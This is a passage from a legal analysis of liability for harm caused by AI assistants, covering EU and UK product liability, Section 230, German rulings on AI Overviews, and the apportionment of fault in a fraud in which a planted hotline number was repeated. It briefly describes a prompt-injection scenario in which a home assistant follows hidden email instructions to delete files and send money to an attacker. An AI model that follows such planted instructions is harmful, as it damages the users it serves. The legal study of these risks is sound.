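The rule applies most naturally to an AI tool for doctors. Suppose a developer tells a hospital that its tool misses 8% of a certain kind of tumour and that a radiologist should read every scan independently. If the hospital uses the tool alone and misses a patient's tumour, the developer can argue that it warned the right person. Courts would have to extend the rule to protect the insurer's vendor, since a help desk has no equivalent of a doctor's judgment. But the reasoning in *Holmes* could cover a vendor that told the insurer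 to check every telephone number against its directory.

The warning must be specific enough to act on. An insurer warned only that "answers may contain errors" would not learn that strangers can plant telephone numbers for the assistant to find, or that a simple comparison would expose them. The intermediary must also be able to use the warning. The Restatement (Third) requires a drug manufacturer to warn patients directly if it has reason to know that doctors will not be in a position to reduce the risk, as in a mass vaccination programme where no doctor sees each patient.

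The experiments on automation bias could affect a vendor's liability. If a developer's own trials show that radiologists miss most of the tool's errors, the developer knows that the instruction "a doctor must review every result" will not prevent much harm. Under the Restatement (Third), a manufacturer should also adopt a safer design when it reasonably can, even if it has warned about the danger. A vendor is in a weak position if it wrote a warning when it could have spent an afternoon restricting the assistant to the insurer's own pages.

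### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has used legislation to answer some of the questions that American courts are still deciding. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Member states must adopt it into national law by 9 December 2026.

The Directive covers products that first reach the EU market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December 2026", while the old law still applied only to products from before that day, so neither law would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected this by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

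An assistant already on the market generally stays under the old law. But if an update or its own continued learning substantially changes it, the Directive treats the changed version as newly launched. A vendor that replaces the model behind its assistant in 2027 may therefore bring the assistant under the new rules.

**Software and information.** The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly includes software in its definition of a product, in Article 4. Recital 13, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the articles, confirms that AI systems count, whether the customer installs them or uses them over the internet, and that their developers are manufacturers. It also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. The Directive does not cover free and open-source software unless somebody supplies it in the course of a commercial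 activity.

The exclusion of information resembles the rule in *Winter*. In *VI v Krone* (2021), decided under the old law, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a severe skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The vendor could argue that a false telephone number should be treated the same way. The policyholder would reply that the defect was in the software that selected the number, which is the distinction Conway drew in *Garcia*. No court has yet decided the point under the new Directive.

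Under Article 7 of the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, the effect of any ability to keep learning and any relevant cybersecurity requirements. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour, so it is a poor defence to argue that the system acted by itself. Under recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so disclaimers have less effect under the Directive than they did in *Walters*.

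**Who counts as the manufacturer.** The insurer could also count as a manufacturer, because Article 4 includes a business that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its own name on a product. If the insurer calls the assistant "Ask Acme" and does not mention the vendor, a victim might sue the insurer under the Directive as well as in negligence. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service also becomes a manufacturer. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

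**Proof.** The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier:

1. The claimant first presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
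3. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions. Under Recital 48, a claimant does not have to explain the AI system's particular characteristics to show that proof is too difficult. This would help a patient whose expert cannot work out why a diagnostic model missed a tumour.

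**Defences.** A manufacturer is normally not liable if it proves that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. This defence fails if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within its control. The manufacturer can also argue that scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough to reveal the defect, although member states may remove that defence. A vendor would struggle to use this argument for hallucinations, which researchers have been measuring for years. A contract cannot limit the manufacturer's liability to the victim, but the insurer and the vendor may agree how to share the cost.

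### When an outsider exploits the defect

Under Article 13, the manufacturer's liability to the victim is neither reduced nor excluded when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. National law may still let the manufacturer recover some of what it pays from the exploiter.

The 1985 law already contained a rule about third parties, but the cybersecurity example is new. The rule removes much of the argument over intervening acts that a victim would face in a negligence claim. The victim does not need to show that the crime was very likely, or that preventing it was the reason for a duty of care. But they must still show that the product was defective, and a successful attack does not prove this by itself, because a sufficiently determined attacker can defeat even a well-designed product.

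A court may reduce or refuse damages if the victim's own carelessness contributed to the harm, for example if the victim negligently failed to install a security update that would have prevented it.

### Why the hotline loss may fall outside the Directive

The policyholder would find Article 13 very useful if the Directive covered their loss, but it probably does not. Article 6 lists the only types of damage that give a right to compensation:

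- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

Under Recital 24, pure economic loss should not trigger liability by itself. The policyholder was tricked into sending $100,000 to somebody else. The policyholder could argue that the money is property, but nobody damaged or destroyed it.

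Suppose a home assistant can read a family's email and manage their files and bank account. An attacker sends the family an email containing hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them, deleting ten years of photographs and transferring €20,000 to the attacker. If the assistant was defective, the family can recover the cost of restoring the photographs, unless they could restore them from a backup for free. They probably cannot recover the €20,000 under the Directive.

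A policyholder who developed a medically recognised depression after losing their savings might have a claim for that illness. The claim would cover losses caused by the illness, such as therapy costs and lost wages. It would not cover the $100,000, because the policyholder lost that money before becoming ill.

Only humans can be injured persons under the Directive, so the insurer could not use it to recover its own business losses from the vendor. A company that has compensated an injured person may be able to take over that person's claim. The Directive leaves other national claims in place, so the policyholder can still rely on contract or negligence. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based claims over AI, so the policyholder could not rely on it.

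### The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987

The UK Act came from the 1985 EU law, and the new Directive does not change it. Like the Directive, the Act judges defects by the safety that people generally are entitled to expect, and prevents producers from excluding liability to the victim. It applies where a defect caused the damage "wholly or partly", so a third party's contribution does not automatically defeat a claim. But the Act is narrower than the Directive in several ways.

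| Issue | Revised EU Directive | UK Act of 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Software supplied online | Expressly a product | Uncertain, because the Act refers to goods and electricity |
| Loss of personal data | Covered | Not listed as a type of damage |
| Damage to property | No minimum value | Only if it exceeds £275 |
| Difficulty of proof | Disclosure duties and presumptions | No special presumptions |
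| Defects that arise after supply | Manufacturer may be liable for software it still controls | Producer has a defence if the defect did not exist at the time of supply |
| Money sent to a fraudster | Probably not covered | Not covered |

The uncertainty about whether software counts as a product is serious for AI vendors. A robot with faulty software is clearly a product because it is a physical object, but a diagnostic tool that a hospital uses through a web browser is not, so a patient harmed by it may have to prove negligence. The defence for later defects also helps AI vendors, because they often change a system long after the customer starts using it. The Law Commission announced a review of the Act in 2025.

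### When the vendor acts as the institution's agent

Employment law offers a claim that does not depend on whether software is a product. The software company Workday supplies many employers with tools for screening job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that these tools discriminated against him. Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, reports the claim that the tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him. Workday denies discrimination.

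In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, allowed Mobley's claims against Workday to proceed on the basis that it had acted as an agent of employers. Workday had argued that it was not Mobley's employer or prospective employer, but several federal discrimination laws define an employer to include its agents. Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday, deciding whom to reject and whom to advance. He had received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no human had made the decision. Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet, which takes no part in the decision when an employer uses the spreadsheet to sort applicants by its own criteria.

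In May 2025 Lin let Mobley's age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over who chose to join. In June 2026 the court again refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday had also argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this argument "odd" because it seemed to expose a California company to the laws of every other state and country instead. The case was still running on 1 October 2026, when *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) described it as a test of whether vendors can face discrimination claims under state law.

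Lin has ruled that Mobley may try to prove that Workday discriminated and that it was the employers' agent. She has not found discrimination or finally decided the agency question. The ruling also depends on the wording of discrimination statutes, and negligence law has no rule that treats an insurer's agent as an insurer.

Her distinction could still influence a court deciding whether a vendor owed a duty of care. A vendor that sells the insurer a search tool for its employees resembles the spreadsheet maker, because an employee decides what to tell the customer. A vendor whose assistant answers policyholders directly has taken over work that the insurer's call handlers used to do, so it would find it harder to argue that it only supplied software and somebody else made the decisions.

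## When search engines, platforms and hosts are protected

The fraudster's hotline number was on somebody else's website before the insurer's assistant repeated it, and a search engine may have helped the assistant find it. These businesses are easier to identify than the fraudster, and some are very rich. But the law often protects a business that only carries, hosts or finds what other people publish. (Freight brokers such as C.H. Robinson are intermediaries too, but these rules concern other people's words and images, not the choice of a trucking firm.)

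### Why the law protects them

Under traditional American defamation law, a newspaper was responsible for the letters it printed, while a bookshop was responsible for a book only if it knew or should have known what was in it. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge applied the bookshop rule to an online service that did not review its forums. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York judge treated a competing service as a publisher because it screened messages for offensive content. A service could therefore reduce its risk by not moderating.

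Congress removed that incentive in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Another reason to protect sites is that they can't check millions of posts. A site that was liable for every post would probably delete anything that drew a complaint, including true warnings about a scam.

Victims bear the loss, and they may have a claim only against an anonymous poster. American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout* describes the lawsuits over fraudulent ads as a fight over whether the platform, the bank or the victim bears the loss.

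### How Section 230 works

Section 230(c)(1) protects a defendant if three things are true:

1. The defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service", such as a website, an app or a search engine.
2. The claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. Somebody else provided that information.

Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider. Two parties can therefore be providers of the same statement, and a website that helped write it loses its protection.

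A platform keeps this protection even after someone warns it about harmful content. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user advertised T-shirts with offensive slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, received death threats and complained repeatedly to AOL. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his negligence claim, even though AOL knew about the posts.

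The second condition allows claims that don't depend on publishing. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a man posted fake profiles of his former girlfriend, and a Yahoo employee promised her that the company would remove them. Yahoo did nothing for about two months. Section 230 barred her negligence claim, but the court let her sue over the broken promise. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons had died in a high-speed crash could sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, because their claim was about Snap's own design.

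For the third condition, courts often ask whether the defendant *materially contributed* to what made the content unlawful. The website in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then matched them by their answers. The court held that Section 230 did not protect the site from a housing discrimination claim over those questions, but did protect it for what users wrote in an open comments box.

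*Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019) is probably the closest older case to the hotline fraud. Dishonest locksmiths pretended to have local premises, and search engines displayed the false locations as pins on a map. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected the search engines, because they had only presented the locksmiths' information in another form.

Social media feeds have been more contentious. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) explains that a platform showing posts in order of time behaved much like a carrier, while one that selects posts by algorithm acts more like a publisher. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) shows that appeals courts disagree about the consequences. One held in 2019 that Section 230 protected Facebook when its algorithms suggested Hamas content. Another held in 2024 that Section 230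 did not protect TikTok when its algorithm showed a child a video of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge". In both cases a user had made the content, whereas nobody outside the company writes the sentences in an AI summary.

### Whether Section 230 covers AI-written text

As of late 2026, no American court appears to have finally decided whether Section 230 covers text that a chatbot or search engine generates. Crowell & Moring wrote in August 2026 that courts had yet to tackle the question. The closest rulings concern advertisements.

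In *Bouck v. Meta*, fraudsters used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to draw people into investment groups, then promoted a Chinese penny stock there. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), a post on Tushnet's blog, describes one advertisement in which Kevin O'Leary, from the television programme *Shark Tank*, appeared to recommend a private group for stock tips. The victims alleged that the fraudsters had created the advertisements with Meta's AI tool, which can turn an advertiser's message into new text and images.

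On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in San Francisco refused to dismiss *Bouck v. Meta* under Section 230. He accepted that Meta's tool would not have produced the wording without the fraudsters' "inspiration", but held that "that language is still the creation of Meta". On the same day, he applied Section 230 in *Suddeth v. Meta*, a case about a similar fraud, where the victims had complained only that Meta's algorithms spread advertisements the fraudsters wrote. Finnegan, a law firm, suggests that the *Suddeth* victims could use *Bouck* as a guide when they amend their complaint.

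Baran, Kim and Halberstadter criticise *Bouck*, arguing that an AI tool works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers and that its output depends on what the user asks for. This objection is reasonable if the fraudster supplied the lie and the tool only polished it, but weaker if the tool added a false claim of its own.

*Bouck* is also a weak precedent. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that Seeborg had to assume the victims' allegations were true and that his ruling does not bind other courts. On 11 June he dismissed the case under a federal securities statute. According to Eric Goldman's blog, in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), the victims had avoided Section 230 by alleging that Meta helped to write the false statements, but that allegation turned their case into one about misleading investors, which the statute bars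 under state law. The mining magnate Andrew Forrest got past Section 230 in 2024 with a similar claim over advertisements that used his likeness, and American Banker reports that his case has reached the stage of exchanging evidence.

Defamation suits against Google have not settled the question either. The activist Robert Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. Google moved to dismiss the case on grounds of damage, publication and malice, but did not rely on Section 230. Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, rejected all three arguments on 24 July. Delaware's threshold for surviving a motion to dismiss is low. Starbuck's support included output from Google's own AI stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, which the judge thought was at least possible.

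James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google over its AI Overviews, the AI summaries that appear with search results. He alleges they said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reported in September that his claim could go forward. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Google had argued that its summaries were starting points for research, not statements of fact, and had pointed to a disclaimer. In an amended complaint of 14 October, Keene alleges that false statements continued until late September 2026, although he first complained in May 2025 and Google privately apologised.

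*Wolf River Electric v. Google* may eventually produce a ruling on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated text. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers of the solar company Wolf River began cancelling contracts in late 2024. They said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit by Minnesota's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but no such lawsuit existed. Wolf River sued in a Minnesota state court on 11 March 2025, and no court appeared to have ruled on Section 230 in the case by early December 2026. In *Defamation by chatbot*, Baughman uses the case to argue that Section 230 does not cover generated text, but she also represents Starbuck against Google.

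A federal appeals court has held that Meta could not immediately appeal a refusal of Section 230 protection (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). A company that is refused this protection early in a case may therefore have to litigate for years before an appeals court considers the question, or settle.

### Planted numbers and invented numbers

As worded, Section 230 may apply differently to a number the assistant invented and one a fraudster planted. If the assistant invented the number, nobody else provided it, so the vendor should fail the third condition. If a fraudster planted it, the vendor can argue that the fraudster provided both the number and the claim that it belonged to the insurer. The vendor would cite *Marshall's Locksmith* and say that its assistant only put the information into a sentence. Eric Goldman's blog draws a similar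 line between new material and verbatim copying.

It would be odd if a vendor had more protection when a criminal exploited its system than when the system made a mistake on its own. The policyholder could reply that the assistant did more than copy a claim from one unreliable page, because it presented the claim as the insurer's own answer, which is why the policyholder believed it. A map pin adds much less authority to a locksmith's false address. The policyholder's argument seems better, but no court has decided the question.

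### The EU hosting rule

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, protects hosts on stricter terms. Under Article 6, a court asks:

1. Did the service store information that a user provided, at that user's request?
2. Was the host unaware of the illegal content? If the claim is for damages, it must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent.
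3. If the host did find out, did it act quickly to remove or block the content?

The host is protected if the answer to the first question is yes and the host either did not know or acted quickly once it did. Under Recital 18, the protection does not cover information that the service itself provides, or a service whose active role gives it knowledge of, or control over, the information.

Under Article 8, governments cannot require hosts to monitor everything they store. Hosts must have a system for receiving complaints, and a complaint counts as knowledge if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Even a host that owes no damages may have to obey a court order to remove something. (Payment-fraud legislation adds separate duties for some platforms.)

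Suppose a fraudster posts the false hotline number on a forum and a victim calls it. The insurer then reports the post to the forum and proves that the number is false. The forum ignores the report, and a second victim calls a week later. Article 6 protects the forum against the first victim's claim but probably not against the second's. Section 230 would protect it against both.

A forum that loses the protection is liable to the second victim only if the victim has a claim under national law. Many courts would find that a forum owes strangers no duty to protect them from purely financial loss.

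The United Kingdom has kept an older EU rule on hosting that works in much the same way. English common law may also help search engines. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), the High Court held that Google was not the publisher of a short extract its software had automatically taken from a web page. An AI summary is harder to describe as an extract.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

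A Munich regional court considered this difference on 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). The claimants were a publishing house with 12 imprints and one of its companies, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. In January, Google's autocomplete suggested searching for the name of the group's online shop together with the German word for "scam", and that search produced two damaging overviews.

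One began with "Yes" and stated that the business was known for dubious practices. It accused the publishers of trapping customers in subscriptions, demanding payments customers had already made and changing names to avoid identification. It also linked them to companies they had no connection with. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different business.

The court treated the claims in the AI overview as Google's own because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. It held that Google had done more than display search results. The AI had assessed the results and presented them in its own words and order, from an opening summary to advice on what readers should do. Most importantly, the overview contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.

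Google unsuccessfully relied on a 2018 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, under which a search engine has to act only after a specific warning about an obvious violation. The court reasoned that a search engine has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it finds, and that the internet would be unusable without search engines.

The Munich judges thought AI Overviews were different. Google could compare an overview with its source pages without contacting anyone, and people could still use the internet if Google showed only links. The judges suggested that Google might have to check an overview only after a complaint, but they did not need to decide this because the publishers had complained on 2 February and a similar overview appeared on 10 February.

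The court refused to limit Google's duty to obvious violations, because that could leave victims without a remedy. The publishers could not sue the linked websites over claims they had never made. Article 6 of the Digital Services Act did not protect Google, because Google was not merely hosting someone else's information.

**Users' ability to check.** Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that a false statement is still harmful even if more research would disprove it. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without opening the paper. The overview was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links. The tribunal in *Moffatt* took a similar view of customers who trusted Air Canada's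 chatbot.

The ruling is an interim injunction, so the publishers had to show that their facts were credible but did not have to prove them fully. The court ordered Google to stop making eight claims about the publishing house and seven about its company, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It rejected two further requests and awarded no damages.

Foo (2026) reports in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* that Google announced an appeal on 12 June. Interim cases in Germany cannot go beyond the higher regional court, so the Federal Court of Justice could hear this dispute only if the parties also fought a full case.

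The ruling only partly helps a hotline victim. The planted number did appear on a source page, unlike the most important false claims about the publishers. But the court also held Google responsible for claims that may have come from customer reviews, because its AI had reworded them.

The check the court had in mind would not have exposed the fraud either. Comparing an overview with its sources catches claims the AI invented, but a planted number would match the fraudster's page. Google would have to compare the number with an independent source, such as the insurer's official website.

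A German victim seeking compensation would also generally have to prove fault, which is not needed for a court order to stop false statements. Germany's main negligence provision does not cover purely financial loss.

### The Berlin decision and other German rulings

Four days after the Munich ruling, another regional court, LG Berlin II, rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI-generated search results. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that the Berlin court did not regard the summaries as the search engine's own commercial communication. The court thought users understand them as summaries of other people's websites, and that the search engine provides only the technical framework.

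The two decisions are compatible, because a company may be responsible for a false factual claim without having advertised anything. But the Munich ruling assumes that users take an overview as a complete answer, while the Berlin decision assumes they recognise it as a summary of other people's work.

Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and finds support for it in an EU code of practice that does not treat every output as authored by the AI provider. The code is not binding and mainly concerns transparency, so it gives little guidance on who should pay for a false statement.

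Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, thinks that German courts are converging on the Munich approach. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a search provider could be liable under competition law for an AI overview, and a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication. Vetrugno also cites the Hamm ruling against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose chatbot invented specialist titles for its doctors. But he does not discuss the Berlin decision. Because Aesthetify's chatbot was answering questions about the company itself, the Hamm ruling is stronger authority against the insurer than against a search engine.

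### Liability for helping a wrongdoer

A victim may also argue that an intermediary knowingly helped the fraudster, which American lawyers call *aiding and abetting*. The Supreme Court explained in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) that this requires more than carelessness.

A gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism statute. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms, recommended its content and did too little to remove it. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. To be liable, a defendant must knowingly give substantial help to the wrongful act, and the Court looked for conscious and culpable participation. The companies had treated ISIS like any other user and had no special connection with the attack.

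The Court contrasted this with *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Linda Hamilton lived with a burglar and kept the accounts for his sales of stolen goods. When he killed a householder during a burglary, she was liable for the death because she had knowingly helped to run the criminal business. A search engine that ranks a fraudster's page by its ordinary rules is much closer to Twitter than to Hamilton. *Taamneh* did not interpret Section 230, so an intermediary can rely on the case even where Section 230 does not protect it.

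Automated checking makes it harder to say what a company knew. In *Bouck*, Judge Seeborg wrote that "even a cursory look would warrant suspicion" about one advertisement. Meta replied that software, not a human, had reviewed it. Seeborg answered that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not use that choice to claim ignorance. A post on Eric Goldman's blog criticizes Seeborg for not explaining when a machine's processing counts as a company's knowledge. The criticism is fair, because software's failure to catch an obvious fraud is better evidence of carelessness than of knowing assistance.

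In *Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court set a demanding test for copyright cases. The internet provider Cox had received 163,148 notices in about two years identifying customers' connections used to share music illegally. In 2019 a jury awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion. In 2024 an appeals court threw out that amount but upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to the infringement.

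The Supreme Court overturned that finding as well. It held that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended them to use its service to infringe. The copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. A provider is not liable merely for continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had limited liability too much. In her view, the new rule applies only to copyright. If so, it does not decide when a search engine is liable for helping a fraudster, and the policyholder can rely on the more flexible test in *Taamneh*. A search engine that kept selling advertisements to a fraudster after receiving proof about that hotline would be more likely to be liable than one that had received thousands of general warnings about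 scams.

English law also sets a demanding test for joint liability. The Supreme Court held in *Fish & Fish v Sea Shepherd* (2015) that a person who assists a wrong is liable with the wrongdoer only if the two shared a common plan. An ordinary host has no common plan with the fraudster, and neither does a careless insurer.

### The site that hosted the number

The Israeli researchers found that fraudsters plant many of their numbers on university and government websites. Section 230 expressly covers online services offered by educational institutions. If a visitor posted such a number on a university's forum, US law would probably protect the university even if it ignored a warning.

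A 2026 case about Google's app store supports this. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California applied Section 230 to claims that Google had falsely advertised the store as safe when it contained fraudulent cryptocurrency apps. The judge allowed the claimants to amend their complaint.

The university's position in the EU is less certain. The Digital Services Act covers services that businesses normally provide for payment, which can come from advertising, so a university's free forum may fall outside it. If the Act does apply, the university keeps its protection by removing the number quickly after a proper complaint. AI tools may keep repeating the number from archived copies, which the university would not be hosting. The Act would not protect the university if an employee had copied the number onto the university's own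 page of useful contacts.

### The insurer that forwarded the vendor's output

The insurer might also try to rely on Section 230, which protects users of online services as well as providers. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a handyman emailed a museum security newsletter to say that a lawyer owned paintings looted by the Nazis. The newsletter's operator lightly edited the email and sent it to subscribers. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 could protect the operator if a reasonable person in his position would have thought the handyman meant the email for publication. The insurer would argue that it too had only forwarded someone else's words.

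This argument is weak in the hotline case. The insurer decided what the assistant would do and presented the answers as its own, so a court could find the insurer partly responsible for developing them. The policyholder can also rely on promises in the insurance policy, as Barnes relied on Yahoo's promise to remove the fake profiles. The insurer would have a better chance if it had only posted a vendor's report on its website under the vendor's name.

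The insurer is even less likely to be protected under the Digital Services Act. Article 6 does not protect a host when the person who provided the information was acting under the host's authority or control, and the vendor supplied answers on the insurer's behalf rather than storing its own message on the insurer's website. Even if the fraudster counts as the source of the number, the fraudster never asked the insurer to store anything.

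## How the loss is divided and who finally pays

Suppose the policyholder sues the insurer and the vendor over the $100,000, and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the fraudster, 25% to the insurer for not checking the number, 10% to the vendor for letting the assistant copy numbers from the open web, and 5% to the policyholder for ignoring a fraud warning from the bank. The fraudster can't pay, so someone else has to bear that $60,000 share.

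### Several liability and joint and several liability

Under *several liability*, each wrongdoer pays only its own share. The insurer owes $25,000 and the vendor $10,000. The policyholder therefore recovers $35,000 and bears the other $65,000, despite being only 5% at fault.

Under *joint and several liability*, the victim may recover the whole award from any one wrongdoer. The award is $95,000 after subtracting the policyholder's own 5%, and the policyholder can collect all of it from the insurer.

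The insurer can then claim *contribution* from the vendor. When one wrongdoer can't pay, American courts usually divide the loss among the others in proportion to their fault. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), the two solvent defendants were 10% and 40% at fault, and a California appeal court made them bear 20% and 80% of the loss. Here the insurer and the vendor are at fault in the ratio 25 to 10, so the insurer ends up paying $67,857 and the vendor $27,143.

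American states are split between these rules, and many have adopted compromises. Some impose joint and several liability only on a defendant whose fault passes a threshold, often 50% or 51%, so the insurer's 25% would be too low. Others use *reallocation*, which divides an uncollectible share among everyone else at fault, including the victim, in proportion to their fault. The policyholder then bears $12,500 instead of $5,000.

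| Rule | Policyholder recovers | Insurer pays | Vendor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $35,000 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Reallocation | $87,500 | $62,500 | $25,000 |
| Joint and several liability, after contribution | $95,000 | $67,857 | $27,143 |
| Joint and several liability, if a contract caps the vendor's share at $12,000 | $95,000 | $83,000 | $12,000 |

### When the missing wrongdoer is a criminal

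Under several liability, comparing the insurer's carelessness with the fraudster's crime can mean that the insurer pays less when the crime is worse, because the fraudster's percentage is larger. This can happen even if the insurer's job was to guard against that crime.

Under Section 14 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability, a defendant who is liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong must pay the intentional wrongdoer's share as well as its own. The insurer would owe $85,000 (its own 25% and the fraudster's 60%), even in a state that otherwise uses several liability. The vendor would still owe $10,000 if its duty did not include guarding against fraud.

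The Indiana Supreme Court declined to adopt section 14 in *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013), excerpted by the Indiana Office of Court Services. A former employee had murdered a guest at an Indianapolis motel. The jury put 97% of the fault on the killer, 2% on the motel's owner and 1% on the guest, so the owner owed about $41,000 of the $2.07 million in damages. The court held that Indiana's statute requires juries to compare intentional wrongs with careless ones and has abolished joint and several liability. It added that making the owner pay the killer's share would be incongruous because the statute bars the owner from claiming contribution from the killer.

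Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota take a similar approach. Courts in Kansas, Florida and Tennessee have refused to let careless defendants reduce their liability by pointing to a crime they should have prevented. If a court left the fraudster out of the comparison and the jury kept the other shares in the same ratio, the insurer's share would rise to 62.5%, past a 51% threshold for joint and several liability.

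Even where juries compare fault, they need not give the criminal the largest share. The Indiana court had earlier upheld a verdict that put more fault on a careless business than on the attacker, because the jury could have found that the crime would not have been possible without the business's carelessness.

### The victim's own carelessness

The policyholder's 5% share of the fault costs them $5,000 under *comparative negligence*, which reduces damages in proportion to the victim's fault. A few American states, including Maryland, still apply the older rule of *contributory negligence*, which denies any recovery to a victim who is even slightly at fault. Many other states deny recovery only if the victim's fault reaches 50% or 51%.

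Trusting the phone number on the insurer's website is unlikely to count as careless, for the reasons the tribunal gave in *Moffatt*. The policyholder's conduct on the call is easier to criticise, because insurers pay claims and have no obvious reason to ask a claimant for $100,000.

When a claimant is partly at fault, English courts reduce damages by whatever amount they think just and equitable. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*, report that the final UK Legal Statement covers this question, which the draft left out. According to the Statement, which contains no new rule for AI, the reduction is likely to depend largely on whether the user was a business and how far they checked the output. A company that called the false hotline even though it had the insurer's real number in its accounts system could have its damages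 reduced more than a consumer would.

### England's Contribution Act

In England, each wrongdoer who causes the same damage is normally liable for all of it, so the policyholder could recover the full $95,000 from the insurer. The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 then governs what the insurer can recover from the vendor. The judge sets a just and equitable share based on each party's responsibility, which can range from nothing to full reimbursement. An insurer that settles in good faith can claim from the vendor without proving its own liability, provided the facts alleged against it would have made it liable if proved.

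The insurer can recover from the vendor under the Act only if the vendor is also liable to the policyholder for the same damage. If an English court held that the vendor owed the policyholder no duty over a purely financial loss, the insurer would have to sue for breach of the supply agreement instead. An NHS trust that has compensated an injured patient is better placed to recover from the developer of a defective diagnostic tool, because the patient's harm is physical.

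The Act also lets businesses limit or exclude contribution by contract. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin point out that contracts between companies in the supply chain will usually matter more than any other rule.

### Caps, warranties and indemnities

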